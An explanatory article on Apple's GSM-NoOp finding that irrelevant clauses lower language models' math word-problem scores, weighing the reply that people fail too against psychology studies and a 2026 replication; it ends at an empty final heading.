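# The "humans fail too" reply to Apple's GSM-NoOp result on language models and reasoning

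## Apple's result and the reply that people fail too

A large language model is a computer program that learns from a huge body of text to predict what comes next, which lets it answer questions in ordinary language. Researchers disagree about whether such models reason or only imitate reasoning. Many look for evidence in school math word problems, because these usually have a single right answer and take only a few steps of arithmetic. A common test is GSM8K, a public set of more than 8,000 grade-school word problems. By 2024, the best models solved about 95% of them.

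In October 2024, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and four colleagues at Apple reported in *GSM-Symbolic* that language models' scores fell steeply when one irrelevant clause was added to each problem. They called the altered problems GSM-NoOp because the added clause performs no operation in the solution. They suggested that the models match patterns from their training data rather than reason. Critics replied that unneeded numbers also mislead schoolchildren and some adults, and that nobody concludes from this that those people cannot reason. The exchange mixes three questions: whether people make the same errors, whether the errors show a lack of reasoning, and whether anyone can rely on a system that makes them.

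### How the test works

The Apple team picked 100 problems at random from the GSM8K test set and turned each into a template. In one original problem, Sophie gets out 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals and 9 stacking rings for her nephew, then buys a tube of bouncy balls that brings the total to 62 toys. The solver has to work out that the tube held 14 balls. The template replaces Sophie's name, the nephew and all the numbers with blanks, and includes a condition that keeps the arithmetic consistent. The team filled in each template 50 times to produce 5,000 problems, or 50 sets of 100. This collection is GSM-Symbolic, and a model's score on it is its average accuracy over the 50 sets.

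For GSM-NoOp, the team took the same templates and added statements that look relevant but don't change the answer. An unneeded number or statement like this is called a distractor. In the best-known example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday and 58 on Saturday. On Sunday he picks double Friday's number, but five of Sunday's kiwis are rather small. How many kiwis does he have? He picks 2 × 44 = 88 on Sunday, so the total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, since the small kiwis still count. The paper prints the answers of two models, OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B. Both correctly calculated 88 for Sunday, but then subtracted the five small kiwis and got 44 + 58 + 83 = 185.

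The other printed failures are similar. Liam buys 24 erasers at $6.75, 10 notebooks at $11 and a ream of paper at $19, and the problem mentions that prices were 10% lower last year because of inflation. He owes $291 at today's prices, but OpenAI's o1-preview cut every price by 10% and answered $261.90. In a third problem, someone buys 10 loaves at $9 and 10 muffins at $3, and plans to give away three loaves and two muffins. The problem asks how much more the loaves cost than the muffins. The answer is $60, but both o1 models left out the donated items and answered $39. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that models tend to turn statements into operations without grasping what they mean. For instance, the models often multiplied when a problem mentioned a discount, whatever the context.

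Before each test question, the model saw eight GSM8K problems with worked solutions and an instruction to think step by step. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for eight of the 25 models. They all date from 2024 or earlier, and the companies that made them have since released much stronger ones.

| Model | Full GSM8K | GSM-Symbolic | GSM-NoOp | Fall from GSM8K to GSM-NoOp, in percentage points |
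|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 94.9 | 92.7 | 77.4 | 17.5 |
| o1-mini | 95.1 | 94.5 | 66.0 | 29.1 |
| GPT-4o | 95.2 | 94.9 | 63.1 | 32.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 94.2 | 91.7 | 54.1 | 40.1 |
| Gemma2-27b-it | 89.7 | 88.3 | 30.0 | 59.7 |
| Llama3-8b-instruct | 76.0 | 74.6 | 18.6 | 57.4 |
| Phi-3-mini | 83.7 | 80.7 | 18.0 | 65.7 |
| Gemma2b | 12.1 | 8.2 | 4.7 | 7.4 |

The extra length of the problems cannot explain all of the drop in scores. Apple also built a set called GSM-P2, which adds two clauses that do affect the answer to each problem. On that set o1-preview scored 94.0 and GPT-4o 88.0, so adding one irrelevant clause lowered both models' scores more than adding two relevant ones.

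Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2024) reanalysed Apple's published figures in *Towards more rigorous evaluations*, testing each model separately. Every model did significantly worse on GSM-NoOp, so the fall is not due to chance. On GSM-Symbolic, only three of the 25 models did significantly worse than on the original problems, and one did significantly better. The researchers were unimpressed by much of Apple's paper, but they considered the irrelevant clauses its most interesting part for the dispute over reasoning and pattern matching.

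### What the 65% measures

The most widely repeated figure was a drop of "up to 65%", from the paper's abstract. It refers to Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, whose accuracy fell 65.7 percentage points, from 83.7% on the full GSM8K to 18.0% on GSM-NoOp. In relative terms, the model lost about 78% of its correct answers. Part of the drop had nothing to do with distractors, because new names and numbers alone had lowered accuracy to 80.7%. That leaves 62.7 points for the added clause.

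Few of the news reports explained this. Futurism's *Fake It Till You Make It* gave the range of losses as 17.5 to 65.7 "percent". Those are the drops in percentage points for o1-preview and Phi-3-mini, and the range leaves out Gemma2b, which lost only 7.4 points because it could hardly solve the original problems either. The share of problems that a model got exactly right fell by up to 65.7 points, but heise online's *Apple study* described some results as "off by as much as 65 percent", as though the models' answers had missed by that margin. A wrong answer of 185 kiwis, for example, is off by less than 3%.

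### Worked examples did little to help

A natural objection is that the models had no warning that a problem might contain irrelevant details. All eight worked examples came from ordinary GSM8K problems, in which nearly every number is used, and a solver who has just seen them may expect the next problem to be similar. Mirzadeh and colleagues therefore changed the examples in two ways.

In one version, all eight examples were distractor-free variants of the target question, taken from GSM-Symbolic. The model saw the correct chain of steps eight times, and the target question differed only in its numbers and the added irrelevant clause. For the models in the main comparison, accuracy stayed within the usual spread of their earlier GSM-NoOp scores. In the other version, the eight examples came from different GSM-NoOp problems, each with an irrelevant statement that the printed solution did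 not use. Llama-3-8B did no better than before, and Phi-3 did slightly worse.

The exceptions were some models that were considerably weaker on GSM8K and GSM-Symbolic but did much better when given eight variants of the same problem. The authors called this "a very notable observation" but did not explain it.

The failure of the examples is also hard to explain by pattern matching. If a model answers by imitating solution steps, eight copies of the right steps in the prompt should be easy to imitate. Ivanova and colleagues made this point, saying the result might suggest that the models struggle to match patterns within the prompt. The two accounts are compatible if habits from training outweigh anything in the prompt, but the experiment does not show that they do.

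Mirzadeh and colleagues also concluded that neither examples nor fine-tuning (further training on a chosen set of problems) would easily fix the weakness. Their evidence on fine-tuning is weaker. They trained one model, Phi-3.5, on 10,000 problems that each had one extra necessary clause. It improved slightly on problems of that kind and got worse on those with two extra clauses. The experiment tested longer problems, so it does not show whether a model can learn to ignore an irrelevant remark.

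### What Apple concluded about reasoning

The authors describe logical reasoning as "a critical trait of intelligent systems", a phrase that covers people as well as machines. They contrast it with "probabilistic pattern-matching", by which they mean searching for the closest material in the training data without properly understanding the concepts. They grant that this search goes beyond memorising words and that models can match fairly abstract steps, but they think it still falls short of formal reasoning. Their experiments test for this difference by checking consistency. If two problems need the same steps, a solver who reasons should handle both in the same way, even if the names, numbers or passing remarks differ. A child who changed method because of a remark about small kiwis would also fail this test.

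Mehrdad Farajtabar, the senior author, was less strict about the word "reasoning" in a thread on X. In a passage quoted in the Los Angeles Times column *These Apple researchers just showed that AI bots can't think*, he conceded that pattern matching is a weak type of reasoning by some definitions, though not genuine reasoning by others. The dispute is therefore partly about how to define reasoning.

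The paper states firmly that GSM-NoOp exposes "a critical flaw" in the models' ability to understand mathematical concepts and pick out relevant information, but it is more careful about the cause. The well-known sentence in the abstract, that current models are not capable of genuine logical reasoning, begins with "We hypothesize" and refers to the decline in scores as problems gain more clauses. The irrelevant clauses come up only in the next sentence. The discussion of GSM-NoOp says the drops are "potentially" due to pattern matching, and the conclusion says the models' reasoning "may resemble sophisticated pattern matching more than true logical reasoning". The absence of reasoning is therefore the paper's favoured explanation for the measured fall in accuracy.

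### No people took the test

The paper has no human baseline, because it doesn't report how people score on the same problems under comparable conditions. Melanie Mitchell, an expert on cognition and AI at the Santa Fe Institute, regretted the omission in *The LLM Reasoning Debate Heats Up* (2024), an essay published within weeks of the paper.

The paper does mention schoolchildren, but in a remark about a different experiment. When the team changed only the proper names in the problems, scores still varied from set to set, and they wrote that such variation "would not be expected from a grade-school student with genuine mathematical understanding". Farajtabar asked on X whether a pupil's test score would vary by about 10% if only the names changed, a question that The Decoder's *Apple AI researchers question OpenAI's claims about o1's reasoning capabilities* reproduced. Most people would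 say no, and they may well be right, but no one measured this in children, and an expectation about changed names doesn't show how a child would treat the irrelevant detail about five small kiwis.

### How the press went further

The Los Angeles Times column compared language models with schoolchildren, although Apple had no data on children. It opened with the kiwi problem and congratulated readers who answered 190 on doing as well as "the average grade school kid". It then attributed to the researchers the view that schoolchildren are much better than the models at telling relevant information from irrelevant details. The Star (2024), a Malaysian newspaper, reprinted the column on 5 November. 9to5Mac, a site for Apple enthusiasts, wrote that "even schoolchildren quickly learn to disregard" irrelevant data.

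The column also reported that more than 20 state-of-the-art models "consistently got it wrong". For GSM-NoOp as a whole, that is roughly fair to the 21 smaller models, none of which scored above 30%, but wrong about the four strongest. GPT-4o solved 63.1% of the problems and o1-preview 77.4%. The paper shows two wrong answers to the kiwi problem, but Apple otherwise published only averages, so readers cannot tell how many of the 25 models missed it. One reader of the Apple news site AppleInsider gave GPT-4o a lightly reworded version and posted its answer, 190, which is correct. A single trial proves little, but it is some evidence against "consistently".

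AppleInsider's *Apple's study proves that LLM-based AI models are flawed* made a different mistake when it said the study concluded that there is "just no way you can build reliable agents on this foundation". That sentence comes from *LLMs don’t do formal reasoning*, a blog post about the study by Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of language models. AppleInsider also credited the study with the line "We found no evidence of formal reasoning in language models", which Farajtabar had written on X. Slashdot, which many programmers read, repeated both attributions in *Study Done By Apple AI Scientists Proves LLMs Have No Ability*. Readers who learned of the result from these reports would have mistaken a hypothesis for a finding and a critic's verdict on reliability for the researchers' own.

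### The reply

The reply came quickly and mostly from people commenting online. On 14 October 2024, a user called litghost wrote in *A rose by any other name*, a thread on the discussion site MetaFilter, that coping with useless information is among the "skills that humans need to be taught". The commenter thought models could learn it too, and pointed to the newest ones in Apple's results. On GSM-NoOp, GPT-4o-mini scored 54.1, GPT-4o 63.1, o1-mini 66.0 and o1-preview 77.4. A college teacher on Hacker News, another discussion site, reported seeing the same weakness in calculus students.

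Mitchell gave the clearest early statement of the reply, though she was relaying an objection from others, whom she did not name. They had asked whether people who could solve the original problems would also get the altered ones wrong. She guessed that many would, though certainly not all. She added that people, perhaps unlike language models, can overcome such biases through careful deliberation and metacognition, the ability to monitor one's own thinking. She offered this as a conjecture and left the argument for later.

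Ivanova and colleagues come closest to making the reply among researchers writing under their own names, but they address another part of the paper. Apple had found it noteworthy that a model could solve a problem with one set of numbers and miss it with another. Ivanova and colleagues answered that people do this too, because they make arithmetic slips or copy a figure wrongly, and that such slips are not failures of reasoning. They did not extend the point to irrelevant clauses. The claim that people fail on problems like those in GSM-NoOp therefore began informally, based on classroom experience and common sense. The same objection returned in 2025, when Apple published another sceptical paper that used puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi. Marcus, in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, for Communications of the ACM, credited an anonymous account on X with putting it well.

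The reply challenges an unstated assumption in Apple's reasoning. Apple infers from a fall in scores that the models do not reason, which assumes that an irrelevant clause would not mislead a solver who does. People are the obvious counterexample, provided that such clauses do mislead them and that those who are misled can still reason. In October 2024 nobody had checked whether Apple's problems mislead people. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), an attempt to rerun the test on newer models, points out that Apple never released the GSM-NoOp set, so outsiders could not easily check this afterwards either. The evidence about people has to come from psychologists, who have given children and adults very similar problems.

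## What psychologists found about unneeded information in word problems

AI researchers had cited psychology research on irrelevant information before Apple's paper. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, tested language models on math problems with one irrelevant sentence added. They wrote in their introduction that such information may significantly reduce the accuracy of "some children and even adults", and cited three psychology papers. Those papers give little support to a claim about people in general. Studies of ordinary pupils have produced conflicting results on whether unneeded numbers hurt performance at all, and nobody appears to have published a test of people on GSM-NoOp.

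### An earlier test on language models

Shi and colleagues took 100 problems from the GSM8K training set, each solvable by at least one of their methods, and used templates to add an irrelevant sentence to each. Some of the added sentences were on the problem's topic, while others gave an unrelated fact, such as a person's shoe size. The templates also varied the person mentioned and the size of the number. This produced 58,052 problems, which they called GSM-IC, and they tested the models on 4,000 of them.

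In one problem, the task is to find how much Maria will spend on soap in a year if each bar costs $8 and lasts two months. She needs six bars, so the answer is $48. In the added sentence, her neighbor buys shampoo and moisturizer every 10 months. With one style of prompt, the model's solution had Maria buying soap every 10 months and eventually reached $960. With another, the model multiplied $8 by 12 and answered $96. The second calculation doesn't use the number 10, so a distractor can lead to a wrong answer even when its contents don't appear in the solution.

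OpenAI's code-davinci-002, the main model in the study, solved 95% of the original problems when the prompt included one worked example with its steps written out. With an irrelevant sentence added, it solved 72.4%. It solved every altered version of only 6% of the original problems. Its accuracy was 63.1% when the added sentence was on the problem's topic and 80.7% when it was on another topic.

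Accuracy rose from 72.4% to 76.8% when the worked example contained an irrelevant sentence that the solution ignored. An instruction to "feel free to ignore irrelevant information" raised it to 77.8%, and taking the most common of 20 answers raised it to 88.1%. Apple's team later got little or no benefit from worked examples. The two experiments used different models and different numbers of examples, but the distractors may also explain part of the difference, because a neighbor's shoe size is easier to dismiss than a remark that five of the kiwis are small.

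### The three papers cited for people

*The disturbing effect of irrelevant information on Arithmetic Problem Solving* (Marzocchi, Cornoldi and colleagues, 2002) comes closest to supporting the claim. The researchers gave 12 arithmetic word problems to 20 fourth and fifth graders whose teachers rated them as inattentive, and to 20 control children matched for IQ, gender and schooling. Four problems contained only what the solver needed. The other eight also contained irrelevant information, at the beginning or at the end. The two groups did equally well on the plain problems, but the inattentive children chose the right procedure less often when there was irrelevant information, wherever it appeared.

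This result shows that inattentive children are more vulnerable to irrelevant information than their classmates, which is what the researchers set out to test. The abstract doesn't establish whether the classmates were vulnerable too, because it compares the groups with each other and doesn't report how far the control children's own scores fell, if at all. A second experiment, with 19 inattentive children and 18 controls, tested irrelevant numbers and irrelevant words separately. The words disturbed the inattentive children more than the numbers did, although people who make the "humans fail too" reply usually have extra numbers in mind.

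Two later studies also compared children with and without a diagnosis. In *Selective Effect of Inhibition of Literal or Numerical Irrelevant Information* (2005), Fiorillo, Marzocchi and Passolunghi found that irrelevant words did more harm to children with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), while irrelevant numbers did more harm to children with an arithmetic learning disorder. They suggested that an extra number may set off a wrong calculation, as the number of small kiwis did with o1-mini.

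Sabagh-Sabbagh and Pineda (2010), in *Cognitive Inhibitory Control and Arithmetic Word Problem Solving*, tested 30 Colombian children aged 9 to 12. They chose fourth and fifth graders because earlier work suggested that most children have learned to suppress irrelevant information by that age. The 20 children without ADHD averaged seven correct answers and one that the researchers classed as irrelevant. The 10 with ADHD averaged four correct and three irrelevant. Every problem contained irrelevant material, so the results don't show how many more problems either group would have solved without it.

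The second paper that Shi and colleagues cited is mainly about memory. In *Working memory and intrusions of irrelevant information*, Passolunghi, Cornoldi and De Liberto (1999) screened 300 Italian fourth graders and followed 15 who were poor at word problems and 18 who were good at them, with similar vocabulary scores in both groups. The researchers suspected that poor solvers have trouble keeping irrelevant material out of working memory, the system that holds information while a person uses it. In one task, children heard sets of sentences and had to recall only the last word of each. Poor solvers recalled fewer of these than good solvers (10.5 against 13.2) and wrongly reported more words from elsewhere in the sentences (3.6 against 1.1).

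The researchers then read 12 word problems aloud and asked the children to recall what mattered in each. In one, four good friends go to a pizzeria, where each has a pizza for 8,500 lire and a drink for 2,500. The question is how much the bill comes to and how much change they will get from 50,000 lire. The researchers counted the prices, the banknote, the number of friends and the question as relevant, and the pizzeria and the fact that the four were "good friends" as irrelevant. Over the 12 problems, poor solvers recalled fewer relevant details (30.1 against 39.9) and more irrelevant ones (9.0 against 5.2).

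When the children later received six similar problems on paper, both groups underlined nearly all the relevant parts (95% for poor solvers and 99% for good solvers). Poor solvers also underlined 31% of the irrelevant parts, compared with 21% for good solvers, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

Poor solvers answered far fewer of the 12 problems correctly, 2.5 on average against 8.8, but the researchers had selected them for being bad at such problems. The study never compared the same problem with and without its irrelevant details. The problems printed in the paper contain no unneeded numbers, so they hardly resemble GSM-NoOp. Passolunghi herself later described the study in terms of memory, writing with Doz and Cotič in *What Makes Word Problem-Solving Difficult?* (2024) that unsuccessful solvers struggled to recall relevant information and remembered more irrelevant information.

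The remaining citation, Hoyer and colleagues (1979), is the only support for the words "even adults." It examines how adults of different ages solve problems when the amount of irrelevant information varies. Shi and colleagues do not describe the task or report the results, and a study of aging is weak evidence that a stray sentence misleads healthy adults in school arithmetic.

### Ordinary pupils

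The best evidence on ordinary children suggests the opposite. Hickendorff (2021), in *The Demands of Simple and Complex Arithmetic Word Problems*, tested 444 Dutch pupils in grades three to six, whose math and reading achievement was distributed much as it is nationally. They solved 48 problems in two booklets on different days. The problems included bare sums, ordinary word problems, and word problems with one unneeded number.

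In one ordinary problem, 248 of the 684 contestants in a cycling race drop out, so 436 finish. The altered version adds that the contestants come "from 10 different countries". In a two-step problem, Linda works four days for 37 euros a day and then buys a box of DVDs for 24 euros, leaving her with 124 euros. The altered version adds that the box holds three DVDs. Each pupil solved both versions of every two-step problem, with small changes to the story so that the pupil wouldn't recognize it.

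Within each grade, pupils performed no differently on problems with an unneeded number than on those without one. Hickendorff had expected the extra numbers to make the problems harder, especially for younger pupils. With eight problems of each type, the study could have missed a small effect, but with 444 pupils it would almost certainly have detected a fall anywhere near the 32 percentage points that GPT-4o lost on GSM-NoOp.

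In *Extraneous information and extra steps in arithmetic word problems*, Muth (1992) gave 140 American eighth graders problems modeled on those in the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a US testing program. Extraneous information and extra steps each reduced accuracy, though the abstract doesn't give the size of the effect. Muth also asked pupils to think aloud as they worked, which revealed several misconceptions. *Word problems*, a review by Daroczy, Wolska and colleagues (2015) of what makes such problems hard, likewise reports that irrelevant numbers or words lead to more errors.

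Muth's pupils were older than Hickendorff's, so age can't explain the disagreement, but the kind of distractor might. Pupils have no reason to use the number of countries in a problem about a cycling race, whereas other extra numbers may look like part of the calculation. Hickendorff's study is larger and pairs its problems carefully, so it is good evidence that ordinary children can ignore a number they have no reason to use. It is much weaker evidence about numbers that seem to require an operation.

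Other large studies examined which children struggle rather than how much a distractor lowers their accuracy. *Solving Arithmetic Word Problems* (1984) gave 200 sixth graders problems with extraneous information and found that reading and computational skill together accounted for 54% of the variation in their accuracy. *Cognitive and Linguistic Predictors of Mathematical Word Problems* (2016) tested 701 second graders on problems with and without irrelevant information to find out which abilities predict success.

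### Skilled adults

Mattarella-Micke and Beilock (2010) looked for a subtler effect in adults. In one of their problems, an architect called Alexis picks up 16 sketches and takes the elevator up seven floors, each nine feet high. Participants had to work out how many feet she travels, which is 7 × 9 = 63. The researchers chose 16 as the distractor because it is the sum of seven and nine, and people about to multiply two numbers sometimes retrieve their sum by mistake. In other versions, the number was close to the sum but not equal, or Alexis set the sketches aside instead of picking them up. The adults made more multiplication errors when the number equaled the sum and the story linked it closely to the main character.

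Their two experiments had only 38 and 21 participants, and later studies have not reproduced the result. Jarosz and Jaeger (2019) found no such pattern for multiplication. A further replication, with new stories and 205 university students, found no effect of the interfering number, the wording or the two together.

Those students made errors on only 7.2% of the multiplication problems, although every problem contained an irrelevant number. This rate is slightly low because the researchers excluded 40 people who got fewer than half of the answers right. The experiment also had no version without the irrelevant number for comparison, and the arithmetic was a single step from the times tables. Even so, an error rate of about 7% makes a large effect of distractors unlikely in adults who are trying. It doesn't support the stronger forms of the reply to Apple, in which adults are misled much as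 the models are.

### Questions that have no answer

A better-known line of research gives children questions that they should refuse to answer. Daroczy and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers told 97 first and second graders only that a ship carried 26 sheep and 10 goats, and asked them how old the captain was. Seventy-six, or 78%, produced an age from the numbers in the problem. This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that children always attend to meaning. Language models have a similar weakness. In *Large Language Models Don't Make Sense of Word Problems* (2025), OpenAI's o3 gave solutions to 29% of nonsensical problems as though nothing were wrong.

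The captain problem is a poor match for GSM-NoOp, however, because it has no right answer. A child has to reject the whole question, and may be reluctant to do that if they expect every school problem to have an answer. The kiwi problem has a right answer, which the solver reaches by ignoring one detail. The children were also only in their first two years of school.

Older pupils sometimes make the opposite mistake and ignore a real-world consideration that matters. Hickendorff gives the example of a problem that asks how far apart Brian and Sylvia live if he lives 17 km from school and she lives 8 km from the same school. Experienced pupils tend to subtract and answer 9 km, without considering that the two may live on different sides of the school. The models that subtracted the small kiwis used an irrelevant detail. Both errors can come from calculating before picturing the situation,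 but we can't infer the rate of one from a high rate of the other.

### A direct comparison with a model

In *Can Language Models Rival Mathematics Students?*, Nikolaiev, Stathopoulos and Teufel (2024) gave people and language models the same problems with and without irrelevant information. They wrote five versions of each of 25 problems in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting arrangements. In one problem, three girls find nine white pearls, and the solver must count the ways to divide them. The version with a distractor adds that the girls are professional free divers who can hold their breath for 8 to 10 minutes. The answer to both versions is 55.

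The participants were 35 Ukrainian pupils and undergraduates aged 13 to 18, all with experience in math competitions. The researchers divided them into five groups of seven, gave each group a different mix of versions so that nobody saw the same problem twice, and analyzed the results of the five best scorers in each group.

These students solved 78% of the ordinary problems and 64% of those with an irrelevant addition. GPT-4's score fell from 82% to 77%. The students' scores did not differ significantly between versions, and the researchers concluded that changes in wording left human performance unaffected. That conclusion is too strong, because with only 25 students, a real fall of 14 points could easily miss statistical significance, as could a difference due to chance. The results are compatible with people being distracted more than GPT-4 or not at all.

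A single problem from another part of the study looks much more like GSM-NoOp, because its unneeded number can easily be mistaken for part of the calculation. The researchers rewrote some problems as stories, including one about a knight who travels from Greenfields to Ponyville by one of three roads, then on to Saddleford by one of five. He also has a choice of seven horses at Ponyville. The task is to find the number of ways to travel, which is 3 × 5 = 15. GPT-4 also multiplied by the number of horses, got 105, and failed the problem on all five attempts. All five students in the group that received the problem got it right, though one problem can't settle anything.

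### How close these studies come to GSM-NoOp

The table lists what each study measured. A fair human baseline for GSM-NoOp would measure ordinary people's accuracy on the same problems with and without distractors that seem to call for a calculation.

| Study | People tested | Unneeded material | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marzocchi and colleagues, first experiment | 20 inattentive children and 20 controls, grades 4–5 | Irrelevant information in 8 of 12 problems | Correct procedure | Inattentive children did worse than controls; no size given |
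| Passolunghi and colleagues | 15 poor and 18 good solvers, grade 4 | Story details | Recall of irrelevant details | 9.0 against 5.2 |
| Fiorillo and colleagues | Children with ADHD, with an arithmetic disorder, or with neither | Words or numbers | Recall and problem solving | Words hurt the ADHD group more, numbers the arithmetic group |
| Sabagh-Sabbagh and Pineda | 10 children with ADHD and 20 without | Words and numbers in every problem | Correct answers | 4 against 7 |
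| Muth | 140 eighth graders | Extraneous information | Accuracy | Lower; no size given |
| Hickendorff | 444 pupils, grades 3–6 | One extra number | Accuracy | No difference in any grade |
| Mattarella-Micke and Beilock | 38 and 21 adults | A number equal or close to a likely wrong answer | Multiplication errors | More errors in one condition; not replicated |
| Captain problem, in Daroczy and colleagues | 97 first and second graders | All the numbers | Whether the child gave an age | 76 did |
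| Nikolaiev and colleagues | 25 competition-trained students | Up to a sentence of irrelevant information | Accuracy | 78% to 64%; not significant |

The studies by Hickendorff, Muth, and Nikolaiev and colleagues come nearest to Apple's test, since all three looked at accuracy in people without a diagnosed difficulty. But most of Hickendorff's extra numbers give readers little reason to use them, and the same is true of the pearl divers' breath. Apple's added clauses mention a discount, a donation or a smaller fruit, each of which suggests something to subtract.

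Qu and Gomes (2026), in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, re-created the unreleased GSM-NoOp problems and built a control set whose added clauses have the same length and numbers but give only neutral, less distracting descriptions. They tested both sets on language models but not on people. Because they published their data, a psychologist could give both sets to schoolchildren and adults to find out whether people who ignore a neutral number also ignore one that seems to call for a calculation.

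## Whether the added clauses were really irrelevant

People who write questions usually leave out irrelevant facts, so a reader who sees one may look for a way to use it. If the models did the same, some of the answers that Apple marked wrong on GSM-NoOp came from sensible readings of unclear questions. This explanation fits some of the errors that Apple published but not others, and the main experiment supporting it relied on language models to decide which clauses were irrelevant.

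The philosopher Paul Grice described this expectation in the 1970s. He argued that people in conversation assume the other speaker is cooperating by following certain maxims, one of which is to be relevant. In one of his examples, a driver says he is out of petrol and a passer-by replies that there is a garage round the corner. The driver infers that the garage is probably open, because otherwise the reply would be pointless. Similarly, someone who mentions that five kiwis were small may seem to be hinting that they don't count.

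School strengthens the expectation, because most textbook problems contain only the numbers that the solution needs and pupils get used to using all of them. Some will even calculate a ship captain's age from the animals on board. Mirzadeh and colleagues thought the fall in the models' scores likely had a similar cause, at least in part, because their training problems "included only necessary information".

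Interpreting a question, however, means working out what the writer probably meant, which is different from using every number out of habit. That habit is close to what Apple calls pattern matching. One way to tell the two apart is to check whether any sensible reading of the question leads to the model's answer.

### The loaves and the inflation problem

In the problem about donated loaves, the question is how much more 10 loaves cost than 10 muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each. Both o1 models compared only the items left after the donation, seven loaves worth $63 and eight muffins worth $24, and answered $39 instead of $60. o1-mini described the $63 and the $24 as the net cost of what the buyer was keeping.

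The word "if" makes the donation look like a condition of the question. A reader who takes it that way will look for a cost that the donation could affect, most obviously the cost of the remaining food. The better answer is still $60, because giving a loaf away doesn't change its price, but a careful person could fairly answer $39.

In the inflation problem, by contrast, the task is to total the current prices of Liam's school supplies, "assuming that" prices were 10% lower a year ago. In its solution, o1-preview took 10% off every price, labeled the results as last year's prices, and gave their total, $261.90, as its answer instead of $291.

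The word "assuming" may explain why o1-preview used the 10%, but no sensible reading leads to $261.90. Someone who thought the listed prices were last year's would have to raise them, which gives about $323. A hurried person might make the same mistake as the model, but a careful reader should avoid it.

Apple chose these problems as illustrations, so they can't show how many of the other added clauses were unclear. They also don't show how often the models made these errors, because the two o1 models could give different answers to the same prompt. The team reviewed samples from its GSM-Symbolic templates by hand, and rechecked any question that fewer than two models had solved. The paper doesn't describe any check of whether readers would consider the added clauses irrelevant.

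### What the worked examples suggest

The failure of Apple's worked examples to help models is not evidence against this account. Mirzadeh and colleagues gave the models eight solved variants of the same question, all without the extra clause, and expected these to make it clear that the clause was irrelevant. Grice's maxim suggests the opposite, because a remark that appears only in the ninth version of a problem looks as if someone added it for a reason.

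The experiment in which all eight example solutions ignored an irrelevant statement is harder to reconcile with the idea that the models assumed every fact matters. A reader with that assumption should have dropped it after seeing the examples, but neither Llama-3-8B nor Phi-3 improved. These are small models, and o1-preview might have responded differently. Ivanova and colleagues suggested a simpler test, warning the model that "not all information might be relevant". When Shi and colleagues gave an older model a similar instruction in 2023, its accuracy rose by about five points but remained well below its score on the original problems.

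### The 2026 replication

The 2026 attempt to rerun Apple's test on newer models, posted on the forum LessWrong, tested the account more directly. It covered the version of GPT-4o that was current when Apple published. It also covered Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, one of the strongest models available in March 2026, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

Apple had not released GSM-NoOp, so the replication needed new clauses. Opus 4.6 wrote one for each of 1,000 GSM-Symbolic problems (10 versions of each of Apple's 100 templates). It used Apple's three published examples as a guide. Removing malformed clauses left 945 usable problems. The prompts contained the same eight worked examples as Apple's.

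On the full set, accuracy fell about as much as it had in Apple's paper. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then labeled each of the 945 clauses as truly irrelevant, ambiguous or relevant, and labeled only 117 (12.4%) truly irrelevant. On those 117, the models scored 0 to 2 percentage points lower than without added clauses, a difference indistinguishable from zero. Even GPT-4o, which had lost 32 points in Apple's test, lost almost nothing, so progress since 2024 cannot explain the result. According to the replication, the models had reasonably guessed that the extra facts mattered, because a questioner would have no other reason to mention them.

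The table gives examples of what GPT-5.5 kept and removed.

| Added clause | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The store takes 15% off orders of 50 or more anchors | Kept | The discount doesn't apply to the quantity in the question |
| Luis took three unpaid days off in February | Kept | The question is about a later total |
| Four of the boys are siblings of some of the girls | Kept | No count changes |
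| A review found that three of Qasim's baskets were 2-pointers, not 3-pointers | Removed | The points total may change |
| The items were on sale for €12 each last month | Removed | The problem now has two prices |
| The same bags held 8 kg each last season | Removed | The problem now has two weights |

GPT-5.5 was right to remove the clause about Qasim. If three of his baskets were worth two points instead of three, his total may well be lower, which would make the answer in the key wrong. Some of the drop on the full set may therefore come from clauses that changed the answer. Apple's set may contain such clauses too, but a drop of similar size doesn't show that it does.

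Removing the problem that mentions last month's price is harder to defend. Like Luis's days off in February, that price concerns an earlier period, so a careful reader has no reason to use it if the question is about today. Apple's inflation problem is very similar, and GPT-5.5 might well have removed it by the same standard, even though its wording makes clear which prices apply. The audit may therefore have removed fair problems along with faulty ones.

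### How far to trust the audit

Opus 4.6 also audited the clauses and accepted 36% of them, about three times as many as GPT-5.5. The replication measured how well the two auditors agreed with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The auditors' kappa was 0.32, which is low on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. If that figure refers to the decision to keep or remove a clause, they agreed on about 73% of the clauses. Two auditors who kept and removed clauses at the same rates, but at random, would agree on about 61%.

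The falls in accuracy were also indistinguishable from zero on the larger set that Opus accepted, so the disagreement matters less than it might seem. The stricter set has only 117 problems. At an accuracy of about 95%, its sampling error is roughly four points in either direction, and somewhat more because some problems share a template. The result rules out a fall of 30 points on these problems, but not a fall of a few points.

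Using a model as the judge causes a more serious problem. A model that tends to use a clause in its calculation will probably also label that clause ambiguous, and other models trained on similar text may well treat it the same way. Removing such clauses would then remove most of the errors, including those where the question was clear and the models misread it. The problem is especially serious for Opus 4.6, which wrote the clauses, judged them and was then tested on them.

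To separate these possibilities, several people could read each problem without seeing any model's answer and judge whether the clause changes the result. If nearly all of them called last month's price irrelevant and the models still used it, the models would be at fault. If the judges disagreed, the problem would be a poor test for both people and models. After the judging, the human baseline would have to come from a second group, because scores from the people who chose which problems to keep would mean little.

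Even with these weaknesses, the replication is good evidence that the wording of the clause matters a lot. GPT-4o and the Claude models could ignore many added facts, including at least one that mentioned a discount, even though Apple said models tended to interpret "discount" as multiplication whatever the context. The replication doesn't show that the remaining errors were reasonable.

### Distractors that cannot change the answer

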